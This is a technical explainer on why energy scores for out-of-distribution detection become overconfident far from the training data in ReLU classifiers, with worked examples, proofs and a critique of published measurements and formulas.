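# Why logit-based energy scores become overconfident far from the training data

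## Classifier outputs, energy scores and unfamiliar inputs

An energy score summarises a classifier's raw outputs in a single number. Engineers use it to judge whether an input resembles the training data, so that they can set aside inputs on which the classifier's predictions should not be trusted. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score for this purpose, and it still appears among the standard methods in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a study of contaminated benchmarks. The score has a known weakness in networks that use ReLU units, which are very common. The raw outputs of these networks can grow without bound as an input moves away from the training data, so the score can rate the most distant inputs as the most familiar.

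### From an input to class probabilities

A classifier assigns an input x, which is a list of numbers, to one of K classes fixed in advance. In the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, each input is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 brightness values, and there are ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A network for CIFAR-10 therefore returns ten numbers, called logits, one per class. The logit of class k is written f_k(x) and can be any real number. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

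The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

p(k | x) = exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

The results are positive and add up to 1, and the largest of them is the softmax confidence. The known classes share all of the probability, so the softmax cannot assign any to "none of these". Even for a photograph of a mountain, it divides the probability among classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The split could in principle be even, with 10% for each class, but the exponential tends to make it uneven. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially. If nine logits are equal and the tenth exceeds them by 5, the tenth class gets 94%.

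A classifier computes its logits by passing the input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset. Every layer but the last then applies a nonlinear function to each result, usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU has no upper limit, nothing in this construction caps the logits. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) derives the consequences for distant inputs.

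### Flagging what does not belong

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. This definition is loose, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no exact one in earlier work. Roughly, the paper defines a distribution as OOD if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region contains more than that share but practically none of the training distribution's probability. Pictures of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals, because a picture of a car with its label has no probability under the animal data.

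A detector gives each input a single score and flags the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and 95% is still the customary figure.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline used softmax confidence as the score and treated low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already shown that confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs. It described evolved images that no person could recognise but that a network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

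### The energy score

Liu and colleagues kept the logits and changed the formula. With K classes, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

where the logarithm is the natural one. Large logits make the sum large and the energy strongly negative. Low energy therefore reads as "familiar" and high energy as "unfamiliar". The sign is easy to lose track of, because Liu and colleagues threshold the negative energy, −E(x), so that familiar inputs get the higher score. Their detector accepts an input when −E(x) exceeds the threshold and flags it otherwise. Their general formula also contains a temperature that rescales the logits, but larger temperatures made the two kinds of input harder to tell apart, and they set it to 1.

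Energy can distinguish inputs that have the same softmax confidence. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (10, 0, 0). The exponentials are 22,026.5, 1 and 1, so the softmax confidence is 22,026.5 / 22,028.5, or 0.9999, and the energy is −log 22,028.5, or −10.0001. Subtracting 8 from every logit gives (2, −8, −8). This divides the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp 8, so the confidence stays at 0.9999, but the energy rises to −2.0001. A detector with an energy threshold of −5 accepts the first input and flags the second, while no threshold on softmax confidence can separate them.

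Liu and colleagues give a real example of such a pair. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number from another dataset, SVHN. The energies were −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and −7.11 for the SVHN image. One pair is weak evidence, but on average across their benchmarks, the energy score also accepted fewer unfamiliar images than confidence did.

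An identity connects the two scores. Write f_max(x) for the largest logit. The softmax confidence is exp f_max(x) divided by the sum of exponentials, and taking logarithms gives

log (softmax confidence) = f_max(x) − log Σ_k exp f_k(x) = E(x) + f_max(x)

In the example, 10 − 10.0001 is −0.0001, the logarithm of 0.9999. Liu and colleagues use the identity to explain a weakness of softmax confidence. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so the two terms offset each other and their sum loses information that either would provide alone.

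The identity also shows a weakness of the energy score. With K classes, the softmax confidence always lies between 1/K and 1, so its logarithm lies between −log K and 0. The energy therefore differs from −f_max(x), the negative of the largest logit, by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Anything that inflates the largest logit will lower the energy by nearly as much.

### Reading the energy as a density

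The case for the score does not rest on examples alone. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had shown that the logits of any classifier can serve to define a joint probability density over inputs and labels:

p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

Summing over the labels gives a density over inputs alone:

p(x) = Σ_y exp f_y(x) / Z = exp(−E(x)) / Z

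Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions don't change. The new density uses the one degree of freedom that the softmax ignores, since adding a constant to all the logits of an input changes p(x) but not the class probabilities, as subtracting 8 did above. Grathwohl and colleagues call the result a joint energy-based model, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the construction. In this interpretation, low energy means high density, and a threshold on the energy flags inputs that are improbable under the model.

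This reading holds only if the normaliser Z, the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, is finite, because otherwise Z cannot make the total probability equal 1. For a single input number x, E(x) = x² gives an integral of √π, about 1.77, and the model is a bell curve. With E(x) = −|x|, the integrand grows in both directions, so the integral is infinite and no density exists. The integral also diverges if the energy rises too slowly, as with E(x) = log(1 + |x|). Elflein (2021) raised this point against Liu and colleagues' probabilistic argument in a master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*.

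Restricting the range of inputs partly solves this problem. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a cube of volume 1, and Z is finite for any continuous energy. But a finite Z only guarantees that exp(−E(x)) / Z is some density, and a detector needs one that resembles the density of the training data. Grathwohl and colleagues trained for this resemblance by maximising log p(x) along with the usual log p(y | x), which required a sampling procedure that they describe as less stable. Liu and colleagues used classifiers trained only to predict labels, and argued that such training lowers the energy of the training inputs anyway, because it raises the logit of the correct class.

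That argument looks incomplete. The same training step also lowers the logits of the wrong classes, and at any one input the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to exactly zero. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them changes the energy but not the loss. If energies are lower on familiar inputs, the cause must be how the network shares its weights across inputs, and only measurements can show how far the pattern extends. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more broadly that scores based on a classifier's logits test whether a prediction is unconfident, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

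Even without a finite normalizing constant Z, the energy score can still be used for thresholding, which needs only the ranking of inputs by energy. But the theoretical reason to expect that ranking to be right no longer holds.

### How researchers measure a detector

Researchers test a score on a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts.

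An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, 100% is perfect separation, and a figure well below 50% means the score tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. All three measures depend on the order of the scores, not their absolute level. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, for example, had an average confidence of 91% on noise, yet its AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher.

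AUC-PR needs more care because it depends on the proportions of the two sets and on which one counts as positive. Liu and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, as do Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, which also changes FPR95 to the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same either way. The lowest possible AUC-PR is also above zero. For two large sets of equal size, ranking every negative input ahead of every positive one still gives 1 − log 2, about 30.7%, so a result near 31% in such a test is total failure.

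### Two meanings of "far"

In Hein and colleagues' theorem on overconfidence, an input is "far from the training data" when it lies sufficiently far out on a ray from the origin. Multiplying every number in a nonzero input x by α gives the point αx, which moves along the ray through x as α grows. The training set is finite and therefore bounded, so the distance from αx to the nearest training example eventually grows in proportion to α.

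Benchmarks use "far" differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls a dataset near OOD if only its classes differ from the training classes, and far OOD if its style or domain obviously differs as well. In the 2023 version, by Zhang and colleagues, the near group for a CIFAR-10 classifier consists of photographs of other objects, while the far group holds handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too diverse for this division, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" there mostly means "easy for existing detectors", so good results on the far group are partly a product of the sorting.

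All of these images, near or far, have ordinary pixel values. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, they lie in the same cube as the training images, and with 3,072 values per image, no two points in that cube are more than √3,072, about 55, apart. A ray leaves the cube once its brightest pixel passes 1, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. A third usage, as in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), measures distance between a network's internal features, which also implies nothing about the distance between inputs.

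A few experiments test literal distance from the training data. Elflein and colleagues separate "natural" unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of other things, from "non-natural" ones such as noise, which they describe as lying farther from the data. Their most extreme set consists of ordinary images with pixel values left at 0 to 255 instead of rescaled to the network's usual range of 0 to 1, so each input is a recognisable picture multiplied by 255. A uniform mid-grey image of CIFAR-10 size lies about 28 units from the origin when rescaled, and roughly 7,000 when not.

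## Why a ReLU network's logits grow with distance

Hein and colleagues proved that the softmax confidence of a ReLU classifier tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. Their proof tracks the logits, which are also the only inputs to the energy score. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is affine on each one. Far enough from the origin, a ray stays within a single region, where each logit changes linearly with distance.

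### One affine function per region

Fix which hidden units pass their number on and which output zero, and nothing nonlinear remains. Each ReLU then multiplies by 1 or by 0, and the whole stack of layers collapses into one affine function,

f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of K offsets. Row k of V, written v_k, holds the rates at which the logit of class k changes with each input number.

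The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality, since its pre-activation is either positive or not, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. Such an intersection is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be enormous.

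A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, three hidden units, two classes and no offsets:

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(−x1), h3 = ReLU(x2)

f1 = 2h1 − h2 − 3h3

f2 = −h1 + 2h2 − h3

The network's linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane. In the upper right quadrant, where both inputs are positive, h1 = x1, h2 = 0 and h3 = x2. The logits there are f1 = 2x1 − 3x2 and f2 = −x1 − x2, so the rows of V are (2, −3) and (−1, −1). In the lower right quadrant, h3 is also 0, so the rows are (2, 0) and (−1, 0).

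### Where a ray ends up

A ray cannot return to a region after leaving it. If it did, the segment between a point on the first visit and a point on the second would lie partly outside the region, which is impossible because the region is convex. Each region therefore contains at most one unbroken stretch of the ray. Since there are finitely many regions, there are finitely many stretches, and the last must be infinitely long because the ray is. So beyond some value of α, the point αx stays in the same region.

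From there on V and a stay the same, and the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where ⟨v_k, x⟩ multiplies the matching entries of v_k and x and adds up the results. This is a straight line in α with slope ⟨v_k, x⟩. The largest slope on the ray is s(x) = max_k ⟨v_k, x⟩. Let m be the class that attains it. Far enough out, class m has the largest logit, and dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp f_m(αx) gives

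confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(α⟨v_k − v_m, x⟩ + a_k − a_m))

If no other class ties with m, ⟨v_k − v_m, x⟩ is negative for every k ≠ m. Each exponential then shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1. The offsets a_k can delay this but not prevent it, because they stay fixed while the other term grows in magnitude.

The approach to 1 is fast, as the small network shows:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1, h2, h3 | f1 | f2 | Softmax confidence |
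|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | −1 | 95.3% for class 1 |
| (10, 0) | 10, 0, 0 | 20 | −10 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ for class 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | −3 | −1 | 88.1% for class 2 |
| (0, 10) | 0, 0, 10 | −30 | −10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ for class 2 |
| (0, −10) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% for each class |

Moving the input from (1, 0) to (10, 0) multiplies both logits by ten. The gap between them rises from 3 to 30, and the probability of the losing class drops from about 5% to less than one in a trillion. The input has only moved farther out in the same direction and is no more typical of class 1 than before.

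In the third and fourth rows, both logits fall from (0, 1) to (0, 10), from −3 and −1 to −30 and −10, but the confidence still climbs towards 1. Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it rises whenever the slopes differ, even if all of them are negative. The largest slope is 2 in the direction (1, 0) and −1 in the direction (0, 1). The theorem on confidence applies to both directions, but the energy score behaves differently in them because it follows the largest logit itself.

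### Ties, identical rows and temperature

Confidence approaches 100% along every ray from the origin except two, which together form the network's decision boundary. One passes through (0, −10), the last row of the table, where no hidden unit is on and both logits are zero, so confidence is 50% at any scale. The other passes through (2, 3). Both logits are −5 there and −50 at (20, 30), so confidence also stays at 50%.

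The theorem holds for "almost every" direction x because two classes k and l tie only if ⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ = 0. If the rows v_k and v_l differ, this equation describes a hyperplane, which has no volume. There are finitely many of these hyperplanes, so a direction drawn at random from any continuous distribution has probability 0 of lying on any of them.

Confidence also approaches 100% along directions close to an exception, but more slowly. With two classes, 99.9% confidence requires a logit gap of 6.9. Along (1, 0) the gap is 3α, so α = 2.3 is enough. Along (0.01, −1) the gap is only 0.03α, so α must reach 230. The theorem gives no upper limit on the distance at which overconfidence begins, so only measurements on trained networks can show whether that distance is small enough to matter.

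The theorem's one condition is that no region's V contains two identical rows. If the two leading rows were identical, the logits of those classes would stay a fixed distance apart, and the confidence would level off at a value set by the offsets. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate it unless the output is constant anyway. They add that how to enforce it in training is an open question.

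The constant case is a bigger exception than a tie on a hyperplane, because it can cover a whole cone of directions. If every unit in the last hidden layer is off throughout an outer region, V is zero there. All its rows are then identical, and the logits equal the final layer's offsets however far the input moves within the region. In the measurements below, at least one published model appears to behave this way.

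Temperature scaling, a common adjustment to the softmax, doesn't solve the problem. It divides every logit by a constant T before the exponential, and the detector of Liang and colleagues relies on it. The slopes are also divided by T, but those that differed still differ, so the confidence still approaches 1. With T = 10, the small network's confidence at (10, 0) is 95.3%, the same as at (1, 0) without scaling, and by (100, 0) it is almost 100%. Scaling has only moved the overconfidence ten times farther out. Hein and colleagues point out that Liang and colleagues' method also begins by nudging each input in the direction of higher confidence, which makes it even less suited to catching these inputs. They also rule out adding a reject option to the classifier, and they conclude that no processing of the softmax output can solve the problem without a change to the network.

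### Offsets, starting points and single features

The small network has no offsets, so f(αx) = αf(x) holds exactly. Real networks do have offsets, but their influence on the slopes fades with distance. At scale r, the output of a first-layer unit divided by r is

ReLU(rWx + b) / r = ReLU(Wx + b/r)

and b/r vanishes as r grows. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) carries the argument through every layer. A network's output at rx, divided by r, tends to the output at x of the same network with all its offsets removed. The long-run slopes of the logits therefore come from the weights alone, and an example without offsets loses nothing essential.

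*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) proves that, for networks built from affine, ReLU and maximum operations, the long-run slope along a ray is the same whether the ray starts at the origin or anywhere else. For example, if you add more and more of one fixed noise pattern to a photograph, each logit eventually grows linearly at a rate set by the noise pattern, and the photograph affects only the line's intercept.

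Both results concern inputs in which every number changes at once. In tabular data, such as hospital records, a single measurement may be far out of range while the others look normal. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a version of the theorem for this case, in which one feature is multiplied by a growing factor and the rest stay fixed. The convexity argument still applies, and in the last region the slopes depend only on the growing feature's column of V. The confidence tends to 1 if, in that region, V has no zero entries and the entries of that column all differ.

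Both outcomes occur in the small network. At (1, 1) the logits are −1 and −2, and class 1 leads with 73%. Raising only the second input to 10 changes the logits to −28 and −11, which makes the network practically certain of class 2. If the second input is instead lowered to −10 or −10,000, h3 is off and the second column of V is zero, so the logits stay at 2 and −1 and the confidence stays at 95.3%. This is hardly better for detection, because a score that stops responding to a feature cannot flag extreme values of it. Ulmer and Cinà found such zero entries to be uncommon in their toy example, a classifier for two crescent-shaped clusters. About 6.3% of the points they plotted had a V with a zero entry, and all of these points were in one outer region.

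### Which networks the argument covers

The proof requires only that the network be piecewise affine with finitely many pieces, and Hein and colleagues list the layers that qualify. Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication with many shared and zero weights. Residual and skip connections, which add a layer's input to a later output, keep the function piecewise affine, as does average pooling. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, adds only finitely many pieces. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, which changes only the entries of V in the argument. Batch normalisation is also affine at test time, because it then uses averages stored during training. Some other designs avoid this overconfidence. For instance, Hein and colleagues prove that radial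 basis function networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Layer normalisation can stop logits from growing with distance. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, both computed separately for each input. If all the values grow by a factor of α, so does the standard deviation, and the factor cancels. In a network whose first layer is followed by layer normalisation, the logits therefore level off along a typical ray. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a more general result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on a regression task. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded over all inputs, while without one there are training sets for which the output is unbounded. They also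 fitted finite ReLU networks, with two layers of 128 units, to a sinusoid, a line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the outputs of the plain networks continued in a straight line, while those of the networks with layer normalisation flattened out.

However, the guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weight settings that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalisation. Even with bounded logits, a classifier's confidence can level off at a high value such as 99%.

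GELU is the other common departure from the theorem's assumptions. It multiplies its input t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, so it is a smooth curve with no affine pieces. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), also by Hendrycks and Gimpel, introduced this activation function and noted that it asymptotically equals ReLU. Ulmer and Cinà mention this too but leave open whether their results extend to GELU networks.

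Later work makes it possible to answer this, at least for rays. Ziomek and colleagues prove that GELU(λt)/λ tends to ReLU(t) as λ grows, and that the related Swish function behaves the same way. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) shows that GELU(λt)/λ and ReLU(t) differ by at most 1/(λ√(2π)) for every t, which is about 0.4 for λ = 1 and 0.004 for λ = 100. If a GELU network without normalisation layers receives the input αx, and every layer's values are divided by α, then each unit computes GELU(αt)/α, which approaches ReLU(t) as α grows, and each offset b becomes b/α, which approaches 0. In the limit, the network becomes the ReLU network with the same weights and no offsets. Each logit therefore has the same long-run slope as in that ReLU network, and the confidence tends to 1 in every direction in which the ReLU network has a single largest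 logit.

In the small network, changing the activation lowers the confidence at (0, 1) from 88% to 84% and makes no visible difference at (0, 10).

Measurements on trained GELU networks also show outputs growing with distance, though only for regression with one input. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted GELU networks to the function x² between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other, depending on the sign of its input weight. In a network of 64 hidden units, 34 had positive input weights and grew to the right, while 30 had negative ones and grew to the left. The network therefore grew on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. Of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights after training, and it flattened out on the left.

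GELU is used mostly in transformers, which usually also have layer normalisation. In these models the normalisation probably matters more than the choice of activation, and neither Hein and colleagues' theorem nor the limit argument above applies directly.

### Measurements on trained networks

Hein and colleagues measured how far out the effect begins in ordinarily trained classifiers. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and residual networks for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights known to reduce overconfidence, so the models were not unusually prone to the problem. For each image x of uniform random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the researchers searched for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 at which the confidence on αx reached 99.9%. The table gives the median α over 10,000 trials.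 The last column, calculated from that median, gives the share of pixel values above 1 after scaling, which is 1 − 1/α for uniform noise.

| Training data | Median factor α | Pixel values above the valid maximum |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% |

Hein and colleagues report that scaling far enough always produced overconfident predictions, consistent with the theorem. The distances are moderate. A noise image of CIFAR-10 size lies about 32 units from the origin, and scaling it by the median factor moves it to about 260 units, well outside the cube of valid images. All four factors are much smaller than 255, the factor in Elflein and colleagues' test with unrescaled images. The factor for a photograph could be quite different from the factor for noise.

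The SVHN classifier needed a median factor almost twenty times that of the MNIST classifier. The theorem does not predict this difference, because the factor depends on the gap between the two largest slopes and on the offsets, and training determines both. Half of the noise images needed a larger factor than the median in the table, and those in the slowest directions may have needed a much larger one.

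The second measurement starts from real images. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) gave several models trained on CIFAR-10 unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100. To each image x they added a growing multiple α of a noise pattern n, with values between −0.5 and 0.5, and averaged the confidence at x + αn over 100 such trajectories. Some models had low confidence on the original images, as they should, but all but two of the models reached maximal confidence far enough out. An average can come close to 1 only if nearly all of the trajectories do, so this is good evidence that the effect is not confined to a few directions or to rays from the origin.

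One of the two exceptions was the model that Meinke and colleagues had designed to rule the effect out. The other, GOOD, is more instructive because its architecture has no such safeguard. The same three researchers had earlier trained it to have provably low confidence in a small neighbourhood of each unfamiliar image. In every outer region they examined, all the units of its last hidden layer were off, which is the constant case described above, where V is zero and the theorem's condition fails. They caution that this is not guaranteed in directions they did not try.

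Other networks may also drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues studied convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended towards a single answer, close to the best one a model could give without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to normalisation layers and to features that fade out in high dimensions, and they limit their own claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation. The finding does not contradict Hein and colleagues' proof, which applies only beyond some distance along a ray. Before that point, a piecewise affine network can behave in almost any way, including becoming less confident as its inputs become less familiar.

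## How growing logits drive the energy down without limit

Far out along a ray, every logit of a ReLU network changes linearly with the scale factor α, and the energy stays close to the negative of the largest logit. If that logit increases with α, the energy falls without limit, so inputs farther along the ray get scores that indicate greater familiarity.

### The energy along a ray

As noted earlier, the energy differs from −f_max(x), the negative of the largest logit, by at most log K. It is never above it, so

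−f_max(x) − log K ≤ E(x) ≤ −f_max(x)

Once the ray through x is in its last linear region and α is large enough, the largest logit is αs(x) + a_m. Here s(x) is the largest slope on the ray and a_m is the offset of the class that attains it. Dividing everything by α gives

−s(x) − (a_m + log K)/α ≤ E(αx)/α ≤ −s(x) − a_m/α

Both fractions shrink to zero as α grows, so E(αx)/α tends to −s(x). What happens to the energy therefore depends on the sign of s(x):

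- If s(x) is positive, the energy falls without limit. At some distance it drops below the energy of every training input, and from there on any threshold that accepts the training data also accepts αx.
- If s(x) is negative, the energy rises without limit, and the detector eventually flags the input, as it should.
- If s(x) is zero, the energy settles at a constant fixed by the offsets of the classes with zero slope. That constant can lie on either side of the threshold.

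All three cases occur in the small network of the previous section, which has two inputs, three hidden units and no offsets:

| Input (x1, x2) | f1 | f2 | Largest slope along (x1, x2) | Energy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | positive | −2.05 | 95.3% |
| (10, 0) | 20 | −10 | positive | −20.0 | almost 100% |
| (0, 1) | −3 | −1 | negative | 0.87 | 88.1% |
| (0, 10) | −30 | −10 | negative | 10.0 | almost 100% |
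| (3, 2) | 0 | −5 | zero | −0.01 | 99.3% |
| (30, 20) | 0 | −50 | zero | 0.00 | almost 100% |

The share of directions in which the energy fails can be worked out one quadrant at a time:

| Quadrant | Logit that can be positive | Condition | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | f1 = 2x1 − 3x2 | x2 < (2/3)x1 | arctan(2/3) = 33.7° |
| Lower right | f1 = 2x1 | always | 90° |
| Lower left | f2 = −2x1 | always | 90° |
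| Upper left | f2 = −2x1 − x2 | x2 < −2x1 | arctan(2) = 63.4° |

The angles add up to 277.1° out of 360°, so the energy falls without limit in about 77% of directions. It rises in nearly all of the rest. It stays level only along the two boundaries between the rising and falling regions and straight down, where no hidden unit is active.

Softmax confidence does worse by this count because it tends to 100% in almost every direction, whatever the sign of s(x). Liu and colleagues presented the energy score partly as a way to mitigate this overconfidence, but far from the data the score does so reliably only where the largest slope is negative.

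Where the largest slope is positive, however, the energy can rank inputs even worse than confidence does. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, and many familiar inputs already come close to that, so a distant input can score only slightly higher than they do. Its energy, though, can fall below that of every familiar input by any margin, because energy has no lower limit.

### Why training tends to make the largest slope positive

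The 77% depends on weights chosen by hand. In a trained classifier the share is probably higher, because of how the usual cross-entropy loss adjusts the last layer. As noted earlier, the gradients of this loss with respect to the K logits add up to zero at each input. Let h be the last hidden layer's output vector for that input, and w_k the weights that turn h into the logit of class k. The gradient with respect to w_k is h times the gradient with respect to that logit, so the gradients for all the w_k also add up to zero.

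Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore never changes the sum of the vectors w_k. Weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. If the sum reaches zero, the average of the K logits is the same for every input, so their slopes along any ray average to zero. The largest of several numbers that average to zero is positive unless they are all zero, so the energy then falls along every ray on which the logits have different slopes.

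Real training only approaches this limit. Random starting weights don't add up to exactly zero, and the Adam optimiser doesn't preserve their sum because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

The small network shows how much the sum of the logits affects the energy. Subtracting the average of f1 and f2 from both logits gives (f1 − f2)/2 and (f2 − f1)/2, which a change to the output weights alone can produce. The predictions and softmax confidences stay the same, but at (0, 10) the logits are now −10 and 10 instead of −30 and −10, so the energy is −10 instead of +10. The new network's energy falls without limit in every direction except along the two rays of the decision boundary. Both networks have the same loss, so the loss does not favor the original network, whose energy sometimes works.

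### The infinite normaliser

The energy defines a probability density only if the normaliser Z, the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs, is finite. Z is infinite if even one open cone of directions has positive slope. In a slightly narrower cone, the largest slope stays above some positive number, so the largest logit is positive everywhere beyond a certain distance. Since exp(−E(x)) is at least exp f_max(x), it exceeds 1 in that region. The region has infinite volume, so the integral is infinite.

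Z is infinite if s(x) is positive or zero along even one ray. A ReLU network's logits change at a bounded rate, so the largest logit stays above a fixed value at all points within a distance of 1 from the ray. These points form an infinitely long tube in which exp(−E(x)) never drops below some positive constant. Z is therefore finite only if the largest slope is negative in every direction. A network whose logits become constant in some outer region, as those of the GOOD model seem to, also fails this condition, although its energy does not fall.

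*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) leaves Z out of the score on the grounds that log Z is the same constant for every input. This is reasonable when Z is finite, but when Z is infinite, −E(x) is not a log-density up to a constant. That undercuts the claim by Liu and colleagues that the score is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs.

Limiting the inputs to a bounded range makes Z finite but does not ensure that the probability lies near the training data. Suppose both inputs of the small network must lie between −10 and 10. On each side of the vertical axis, the density is then very nearly exp(2|x1|) times a factor that depends only on x2, except where the density is negligible. Wherever the training data lie, about 86% of the probability is within one unit of the left or right edge of the square, in two strips that make up 10% of its area.

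### How likely is a finite normaliser?

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, estimate the probability that Z is finite. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that the rows of V in each linear region point in uniformly random directions, and gives

P(Z < ∞) = (1/2)^(C·L′)

where C is the number of classes and L′ is the number of unbounded linear regions. With ten classes and 100 such regions, the probability is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Their proof considers one direction in each region. A random row has a negative slope in that direction with probability 1/2, and all C rows do with probability (1/2)^C. Multiplying over the L′ regions gives the formula, which the main text states as an equality and the appendix as an approximation.

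The formula has two problems with opposite effects. The first is that 1/2 is the probability that a row has a negative slope in a single direction, but a finite Z requires each row to have a negative slope in every direction its region contains. The wider the region, the less likely this is. In the plane, for a region that opens at an angle of ω degrees, the probability is 1/2 − ω/360 for each row. This is close to 1/2 for a narrow wedge, 1/4 for a quadrant and 0 for a half-plane. For a classifier with no hidden layer, the whole input space is one region. The formula then gives 1/4 for two classes, but the true probability is 0, because any nonzero row has a positive slope in half of all directions.

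The multiplication, however, treats regions as independent when they are not. Logits are continuous, so two affine functions must give the same values where their regions meet. In the small network, the row for class 1 is (2, −3) in the upper right quadrant and (2, 0) in the lower right, and the first entries agree because the quadrants meet along the x1 axis. A slope that is negative on one side of a shared boundary is more likely to be negative on the other, so multiplying separate probabilities gives too small a result.

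An exactly solvable example shows the size of both errors. If we add a fourth hidden unit, ReLU(−x2), to the small network and draw all output weights independently from a standard normal distribution, the rows point in uniformly random directions, as the proposition assumes. Z is finite exactly when all eight output weights, four for each of two classes, are negative, which has probability (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. For two classes and four regions, the formula also gives (1/2)^8, because the errors happen to cancel in this case.

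They don't cancel in higher dimensions. With d inputs and two hidden units per input, each class has 2d output weights, but there are 2^d regions. For d = 10, the exact probability is (1/2)^(20C), while the formula gives (1/2)^(1024C). The formula can therefore be too high or far too low, so it is not a valid bound. Its practical conclusion still holds, because for inputs of CIFAR-10 size and ten classes, the exact probability in this example is (1/2)^61,440.

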